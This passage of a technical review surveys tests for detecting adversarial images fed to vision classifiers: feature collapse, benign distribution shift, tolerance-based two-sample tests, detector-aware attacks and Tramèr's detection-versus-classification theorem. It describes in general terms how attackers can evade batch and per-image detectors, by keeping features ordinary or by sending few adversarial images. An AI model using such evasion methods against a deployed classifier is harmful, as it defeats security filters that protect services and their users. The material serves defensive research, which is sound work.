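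The experiments used MNIST because it was the only dataset with classifiers that could withstand large perturbations. For each digit, a program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it up to the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

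| Change allowed | Method | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average) | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | By hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | By hand | 88% |

The classifiers that best resisted ordinary attacks did worst on these digits. Among the successful alterations of up to 0.3 per pixel, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained to withstand PGD attacks of that size agreed on none. Another classifier provably keeps the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It kept its original answer on 96% of the program's altered digits, but people had often changed theirs, so it agreed with them on only 63%. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits edited by hand.

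The margin argument, that an attacker has to move the activations to change the label, gives no protection here because the predicted label doesn't change. A feature test could therefore miss the altered images, though this doesn't prove that it would. Tramèr and colleagues studied only the final prediction and note that their result implies nothing about the inner layers. They also cite work suggesting that robust networks have *fewer* pairs of different-looking images with nearly equal scores than ordinary networks do. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns small changes that preserve the predicted label, while the second concerns changes of any size that preserve all the scores. But they don't show whether a robust classifier's features would make a better detector. Running a feature test on the altered digits, which Tramèr and colleagues have published with their human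 labels, would help to settle this.

A pixel test would have a good chance of detecting these changes. A limit of 0.4 is about 102/255, far above the usual limit for photographs, and Grosse and colleagues' test detected somewhat smaller changes in batches of 50 to 100 digits.

The problem is harder to dismiss for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Gao and colleagues tested perturbations of up to 20/255, close to the range where a change may alter the true label.

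### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

An image can also be of a kind the classifier was never trained on, such as a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call it feature collapse when a network gives such an image the features of familiar ones.

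Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The label is almost always the sign of x₁, so the best classifier ignores x₂. It therefore treats (1, 1000) just like (1, 0), even though 1,000 is a thousand standard deviations from the average. This is a mistake if x₂ is a patient's blood test result but correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet, and the training labels can't show which case applies.

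The remedy starts from a network that learns a central point for each class and measures an image's uncertainty by its distance to the nearest one. Training adds a penalty when the output responds too strongly or too weakly to small input changes. Penalizing only strong responses did not work, because a network that gives every image the same features responds weakly and so avoids the penalty.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 86.1% without the penalty and 92.7% with it. An ordinary classifier judged by its class probabilities reached 90.6%. The gain from the penalty is probably real, although the result without it varied by about three points between training runs. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. When the familiar images were clothes and the unfamiliar ones handwritten digits, the penalty raised the AUROC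 by less than a point at best, and stronger versions lowered it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the penalty works, since it constrains the network only along the direction of steepest change and the features could still collapse in other directions.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) states that collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar data from high-level features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) gives a toy example, with two crescents of points, in which an unconstrained network remains certain far from its training data. But the AUROC of 86.1% in the house-number experiment is well above guessing, and a batch test could combine many such weak signals. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would put their averages 1.5 standard deviations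 apart, and comparing 10 unfamiliar images with 10 familiar ones would reveal the difference about 96% of the time. Partial collapse therefore hurts per-image detectors much more than batch tests, while complete collapse defeats both.

The penultimate layer may be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar images. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse with neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to give all images of a class nearly identical activations. Researchers first observed neural collapse in the penultimate layer and later found it in earlier layers. A test on several layers might recover some of the information lost in the penultimate layer, but with more noise.

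Apart from this 2025 work, the experiments on missed changes date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly use small networks, so the size of the effects may differ in larger, more recent models.

Collapse also helps a defender who cares only about attacks, because features unaffected by the weather, the camera and the background can't set off an alarm when these change. A more sensitive network detects more unfamiliar images but probably also flags more harmless ones.

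### Clean images from a slightly different source

A two-sample test's 5% limit on false alarms applies only to clean batches from the same source as the reference set, so the false alarm rate can exceed 5% when the source changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested their USAD statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that another team collected years after CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as possible. At the 5% level, the two statistics flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches from the new set. When false alarms on CIFAR-10.1 were held to 1%, more than 99% of PGD batches were still flagged. The attack therefore changed the spread and stability of the features far more than collecting a new test set did.

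This is encouraging, but CIFAR-10.1 is a very mild benign shift. It has the same ten classes and small image format as CIFAR-10, and its makers tried not to change anything. Holding false alarms on it to 1% also requires a sample of the shifted images in advance. A defender can get one for a planned change, such as a new camera, but not for an unexpected one.

The low false-alarm rates also depend on the number of images. Suppose a test compares one quantity, such as the spread of the features, and a benign shift raises its rejection rate from 5% to 7.8%. With four times as many images in both sets, the rate would be about 17%, and with 16 times as many, about 52%. Zhou and colleagues prove that their test detects any change in spread given enough images, and this includes benign changes.

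A change in class proportions could cause many false alarms even if no image has been altered. Consider an idealised classifier with complete neural collapse, in which two images have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. With ten equally common classes, USAD's spread V, which is 1 minus the average similarity of two images, is 0.90. If one class grows to 40% of the stream, perhaps because users start uploading more pictures of cats, and the others share the rest equally, V falls to 0.80. In a clean batch of 50 images, chance typically moves the estimate by only about 0.01, so the test would often flag the change. Ramdas's two streams of digits differed in exactly this way, so detections that counted towards the test's power in that experiment would be false alarms here.

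Sorting the images by class before testing would remove the problem, but only if the defender knew the true classes. In Grosse and colleagues' work on digits, the defender did not know them either.

### Testing for a tolerated amount of change

Closeness testing checks whether two distributions differ by more than a tolerated amount, ε, rather than whether they differ at all. Earlier methods worked mainly for data with a limited set of possible values. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to images in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* Their null hypothesis is that the distance is at most ε, so setting ε to zero gives the ordinary two-sample test.

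The method needs a distance that means the same thing for different pairs of distributions, and the MMD falls short of this. Zhou and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions with the same MMD and ran a two-sample test on 50 samples from each. The pairs whose points lay closer together gave smaller p-values, so they were easier to tell apart even though the MMD rated all the pairs equally distant. To correct for this, they divide by a term that depends on how concentrated the two distributions are. For a Gaussian kernel,

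NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − A − B)

where A and B are the average similarities within each distribution. If the MMD² is 0.2, two spread-out distributions with A = B = 0.3 have a NAMMD of 0.059, and two concentrated ones with A = B = 0.8 have 0.083. In experiments on five datasets, the correction raised average power by between 0.3 and 2.7 percentage points, so it matters less than the decision to tolerate some change at all.

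A permutation test can't supply the threshold, because here the null hypothesis allows the two distributions to differ. Zhou and colleagues instead use the fact that for large samples the estimate follows a bell curve around the true distance. They set the threshold for the case where that distance is exactly ε:

threshold = ε + 1.645·σ/√m

where m is the number of images in each set and σ measures how much the estimate varies. If ε is 0.10 and σ is 0.3, the measured distance has to exceed 0.140 with 150 images, or 0.113 with 1,500. More images no longer make a tolerable shift look alarming, because the threshold never drops below ε. In return, the defender gives up the exact guarantee of a permutation test. The 5% limit holds only approximately in small samples, and it ignores any error in estimating ε itself.

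Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance ε to the distance between two datasets that the defender already considers close enough. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet works well on Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, so the distance between those two could serve as ε. Without such a pair, the defender can add random noise to clean images and set ε from the strongest noise that seems negligible.

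### Harder benign shifts

Their experiments include much larger benign shifts than CIFAR-10.1. They used features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to compare ImageNet with four variants. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected version, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. They treated one variant as the tolerated shift and used 150 images to test whether another variant was farther from ImageNet than the tolerated one.

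The test's results agreed with a ranking of the datasets by lost accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report losses of 53 points for ImageNet-Sketch, 56 for ImageNet-R, 75 for ImageNet-V2 and 83 for ImageNet-A. The figure for ImageNet-V2 is hard to believe, because the team that collected it found that classifiers usually lose 11 to 14 points on it. It is also odd for re-collected photographs to differ more from ImageNet than cartoons do. If the ranking is wrong, the agreement is evidence against the test. The features may have picked up something unintended, such as a difference in how the images were resized.

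Another experiment avoids this difficulty by staying within ImageNet-V2. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes by how much the classifier's confidence differed between the original and the re-collected photographs, then divided them into ten groups. They set the tolerance to the fourth group's average difference, 0.186. The test flagged groups at or below the tolerance about 5% of the time and flagged groups above it more often, as a tolerance test should.

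They also applied the method to PGD images from CIFAR-10, using sets of 1,500 images and treating an attack of 4/255 as the tolerated shift. Stronger attacks came out as more distant in the test. A defender would not want this tolerance, because the test is meant to accept attacks of up to 4/255, while USAD flagged every batch of ten PGD images at that budget. The experiment shows that the distance increases with attack strength, but not that the test can distinguish an attack from a benign change.

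None of these experiments sets the tolerance by a benign shift and then tests an attacked batch, which is the case a defender faces. The result would depend on whether the benign shift or the attack moves the features farther. If snow moved them by 0.10 and an attack by 0.05, a test that tolerates snow would also let the attack through, because ε limits only the size of the change. The CIFAR-10.1 result is promising because the statistics there measured properties that PGD changed strongly and the re-collection hardly changed. The scaling in NAMMD makes attacks slightly harder to detect, because its denominator grows when an attack spreads the features out.

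### How the choice of embedding changes the distance

A tolerance also depends on the network that computes the features. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared two general-purpose models, CLIP and DINOv3. DINOv3, from Meta, learned from images without captions. The researchers wanted to know whether software can add convincing fog, rain, snow or darkness to photographs from a car, so that engineers can test driving systems in rare conditions. They were not studying attacks.

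They edited 40 clear-day photographs with six programs, two that follow fixed rules and four generative AI models. To measure realism, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of real photographs for each condition and measured each edited image's Mahalanobis distance from it. From this they subtracted the image's distance to a distribution fitted to all the bad-weather and night photographs together, which cancels features these photographs share, such as roads and cars. They also used three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to check whether each edit was convincing and left the rest of the scene intact.

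| Editing program | Average distance in CLIP | Edits the judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 46.5 | 85.8% |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 53.7 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8 | 90.2% |
| Flux Kontext | 99.9 | 62.6% |
| imgaug (fixed rules) | 201.5 | 26.3% |
| albumentations (fixed rules) | 299.6 | under 26.3% |

CLIP and DINOv3 ranked the six programs consistently but gave different distances. Ruck and colleagues explain that CLIP groups photographs of the same condition more tightly, while DINOv3 responds more to fine texture. A defender therefore can't reuse a tolerance set with one model for the other. The distances also rest on uncertain estimates, because there were only roughly 800 real photographs per condition, while a CLIP embedding of this kind has 768 numbers and a DINOv3 embedding has 1,024.

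The embeddings matched the judges' verdicts on the large differences between programs but not on the small ones. OpenAI's edits were the closest to real photographs in CLIP, but the judges preferred those of Qwen and Gemini. The conflict was sharpest for night scenes, where the judges accepted 95.8% of the edits by Qwen and Gemini, yet every program's edits were 65 to 110 times farther from real night photographs than those photographs were from each other. Ruck and colleagues suspect that overall brightness and colour dominate the embeddings, which therefore don't capture whether the streetlamps and headlights are in plausible places.

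The judges are also an imperfect standard, since they are AI models and Ruck and colleagues didn't check their verdicts against people's. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 99.4% of real photographs but only 43.8% of edited ones. The other two accepted far more of the edited ones, so Gemini may have detected flaws that they missed.

If brightness dominates an embedding in this way, a security camera with a reference set of daytime images could set off an alarm every evening. Raising the tolerance to cover nightfall would stop those alarms but also let through any attack that moves the embedding less than nightfall does. A separate reference set for each time of day would avoid that trade-off, but only if the defender anticipated the change in light.

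## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

Most detection experiments use attackers who try only to fool the classifier. The unusual features of their images are a side effect, and an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to avoid them. Because the classifier computes its features from pixels the attacker controls, a white-box attacker can look for changes that produce a wrong label but keep the features looking ordinary.

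The margin argument doesn't rule out evading the detector, because an attack can move the activations into the wrong class and stop among the features of that class's ordinary images. The amplification that makes attacks visible in the features also helps the attacker steer those features. A CIFAR-10 image has six times as many pixel values as ResNet-18 has penultimate-layer activations, so there are usually many ways to reach the same wrong label.

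Both *GraphRectify* (2026) and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) note that attackers who account for the detector have often evaded detectors that read a network's features. Researchers who propose a detector therefore often attack it themselves, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the detector is strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) points out that weak attacks often miss adversarial images that exist, which makes a vulnerable network look robust. Detection rates researchers report for their own detectors are best read as upper limits.

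### Images made to avoid SAMMD

Gao and colleagues made three sets of images with full access to the ResNet-18 classifier, each with a different aim.

| Aim of the attack | Images that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|
| A wrong label | 100% |
| Avoiding the test | 89% |
| Both | 61% |

SAMMD still detected the images made to avoid it. Gao and colleagues conclude that attacking the test also weakens the attack on the classifier.

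The attacker's loss is modest, since a classifier that mislabels 61% of its input is still useless. The figures are also in an odd order, because an attacker who wants both wrong labels and stealth should get at least as many wrong labels as one who wants only stealth. Here, adding the aim of wrong labels cut their share from 89% to 61%, which suggests that the search was far from finding the best images. A better search might have kept more wrong labels, evaded the test, or both.

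Gao and colleagues also argue that SAMMD has a protection other defences lack. The defender retunes the kernel on each new batch, so the attacker can't know the final version and has to attack a version with fixed settings.

Tuning the kernel after the attack helps the defender, because it may expose a difference that the fixed kernel missed. But tuning adjusts only three numbers and doesn't change the network that computes the features, which a white-box attacker has a copy of. An attacker who makes the whole distribution of features look ordinary doesn't need to know the kernel widths. The test would then have to rely mainly on pixels, where tuning helps against some attacks but not reliably.

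Keeping the width secret may not hide much. Zhou and colleagues varied it from a quarter to four times its usual value, and SAMMD's power against ordinary PGD images stayed between 28% and 32%. MMD-D would hide more from the attacker, because its feature network learns from the incoming images. Neither test offers this protection to a defender who has only a few dozen suspicious images to tune on.

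### Images made to hide their spread and instability

Zhou and colleagues attacked their own tests with images designed to fool a ResNet-18 and keep the test statistic low. They made a separate set of images against each statistic, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Every image in a batch was adversarial.

| Test | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD (spread of the features) | 19% | 33% | 42% | 55% | 61% |
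| PCD (stability under noise) | 39% | 71% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| USAD (both) | 82% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ten images, VD's power fell from 100% against ordinary PGD to 19% against the aware attack, while PCD's fell only from 49% to 39%. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attacker can suppress the change in spread but finds it harder to make the features stable while keeping the image misclassified. VD also reduces the whole batch to one number, which leaves the attacker a lot of freedom.

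All three tests recovered as the batches grew. An attacker who knows about the detector shrinks the difference between clean and adversarial features, but a larger sample can still reveal any difference that remains. With batches of 50 images, VD's detection rate was back up to 61% and USAD's was 100%.

The 82% for USAD with ten images is probably too favourable. If an attacker hid only the spread and ignored stability, VD would contribute little, and PCD detects only about half of ordinary PGD batches of this size. USAD should therefore detect not much more than half of the attacker's batches, unless hiding the spread makes the features less stable. The attack on the combined statistic left USAD with 82%, so it may not have found the images that are hardest to detect. Zhou and colleagues report results for each attack only against the statistic it targeted, so their table doesn't show how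 USAD performs when an attacker hides only the spread.

USAD did worse in another experiment, where the attacker also tried to keep the total change small. The average change had a length of 0.072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 4/255 would give a length of 0.87, about 12 times as much. With batches of 50 images, all adversarial, USAD detected 44.8% of the batches and PCD detected 41.5%.

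The same experiment included PFD, a recent per-image detector that also looks for unusual responses to noise. PFD detected none of the images made to evade it. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that their batch tests are substantially more robust. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one per-image detector and one version of the attack, and it compares the share of single images detected with the share of batches of 50 detected.

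### Per-image scores under a detector-aware attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a similar comparison for their response profiles, which summarise how an image matches 70 general prompts in CLIP. For each detector, they made new adversarial images using attacks that took it into account. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | PGD, CIFAR-10 | CW, CIFAR-10 | Flow, CIFAR-10 | Average, CIFAR-10 | Average, STL-10 |
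|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | 82.4% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.1% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.5% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Density | 72.8% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| LID | 68.4% | 66.8% | 61.7% | 65.6% | 64.8% |

Against unaware attackers, the response profiles had scored between 98.9% and 99.9% on the same three attacks on CIFAR-10. After a loss of about 20 points, the detector misses many more adversarial images. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 79% catches about 31% of adversarial images at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones. With an AUROC of 69%, it catches about 17%. In the experiment with unaware PGD attackers, the response profiles caught 93% at that threshold.

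The lead of about ten points over the distance-based scores may not reflect better security. A distance to clean images is a fairly simple function of the embedding, while the response profile passes four versions of the image through CLIP, a graph of prompts and a small neural network. That makes the attacker's search harder, and the results don't show whether an attack failed for this reason or because the detector is hard to evade. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give little detail about the detector-aware attack, so its strength is hard to judge.

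All these tests assume an attacker who can see inside the classifier or CLIP. They don't measure the success of attackers who know about the detector but can only upload pictures to a service.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

An attack exposes a weak detector only if it is strong enough. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) offers a check that requires no attack. He proves that a per-image detector that withstands every attack within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2.

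The detector here is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on a clean photograph x, say of a whale, if two conditions hold:

- It accepts x and labels it "whale".
- For every image within ε of x, it either rejects the image or labels it "whale".

An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to make an image z, which the new classifier receives. If the detector accepts z, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The label is always "whale", for the following reasons.

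1. The search can't come back empty. The photograph x itself lies within ε/2 of z, and the detector accepts it.
2. Whatever image the search finds lies within ε of x, because it is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x.
3. The detector labels every image within ε of x correctly if it accepts it. The image that the search found is such an image, so its label is "whale".

The same reasoning applies to an accepted z, which is also within ε of x. The new classifier is therefore right on every photograph where the detector is robust, so its error rate under attack is no higher than the detector's.

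Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search too many images. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255, which allows nine possible values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers. There are up to 9^3,072 such images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A smarter search doesn't solve the problem, because finding an image the detector accepts is an intractable optimisation when the detector is a neural network.

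The theorem is useful because the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and that nobody knows how to gain robustness through slower computation. A detector's claimed accuracy is therefore suspect if it implies a classifier far better than any existing one. For example, a detector with 90% accuracy under attack at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at the time.

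Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, treating their results against fixed attacks as if they held against every attack. In 12 cases, the results implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Four of the 12 are familiar from the work on pixels and features:

| Detector | Data and budget for the detector | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
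|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, 0.5 per pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, length 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues (density) | CIFAR-10, length 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The check doesn't prove that any of these detectors fails. One of them could contain an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, but Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because many apply a simple statistical test to a network's features. The accuracies in the last column date from 2021, and better classifiers would narrow the gaps.

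The theorem still allows a detector to be robust at up to twice the distance of a classifier. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives an equally impractical detector robust at ε, though that detector may reject many clean images. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. The best guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

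### Why the theorem doesn't directly cover batch tests

The search in Tramèr's proof needs a decision on each candidate image, which batch tests don't give. The proof works for any distance measure, so one could treat a batch of 50 images as a single large input. But a robust detector would then have to reject every batch in which even one image gets a wrong label, and batch tests aren't designed to do that.

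Batch tests such as USAD are meant to do something weaker than detect each adversarial image, and Tramèr's proof implies only a weak classifier when applied to them. Suppose that USAD accepted every clean batch and, whatever the attacker did at a budget of 4/255, flagged every batch in which more than 60% of the images were adversarial. An accepted batch would then have at most about 60% wrong labels. The search in the proof would produce a classifier that labels at least about 40% of images correctly at 2/255, while existing classifiers already reached 79% at twice that budget. A batch test could therefore perform this well without implying a breakthrough in classification. This removes Tramèr's reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the test is secure.

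According to Zhou and colleagues, their test does not give verdicts on single images, but in return it controls the rate of false alarms and has more power with larger groups of images.

### Attackers who send only a few images

That trade-off lets an attacker avoid detection by sending few adversarial images. When a batch of 50 contained one adversarial image, USAD flagged batches no more often than its false-alarm rate, even though the attacker used a large budget and did not try to hide. An attacker who needs only one image to get past a filter therefore has no reason to disguise that image's features from a batch test.

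Larger batches don't solve this problem, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the fraction of incoming images that are adversarial. If that fraction is one in 1,000, USAD would need an effective sample of about 330,000 to reach 65% power. With reference and incoming sets of equal size, that means about 670,000 images in each, and by then the attacker would have sent about 670 adversarial images.

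An attacker is harder to detect when they both make the features of adversarial images more like those of clean images and send a smaller share of adversarial images. Halving both the difference in features and the share of adversarial images raises the number of images needed for detection 16-fold.

The number of clean images around an adversarial one doesn't affect a per-image detector, but the detector doesn't combine evidence from repeated attempts either. If it catches each adversarial image independently with 95% probability, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A batch test becomes more likely to raise an alarm as an attacker makes more attempts. Testing each account's images separately would strengthen this effect by raising the share of adversarial images in the attacker's batches, though the attacker could respond by opening more accounts.

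Zhou and colleagues suggest using a batch test to detect an attack and a per-image detector to identify the adversarial images. They also show how to split VD and PCD into a contribution from each image, so that a defender can inspect the largest contributors first. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to the batch test, not to this ranking. A per-image detector would also face the same kind of attacker who evaded PFD every time.
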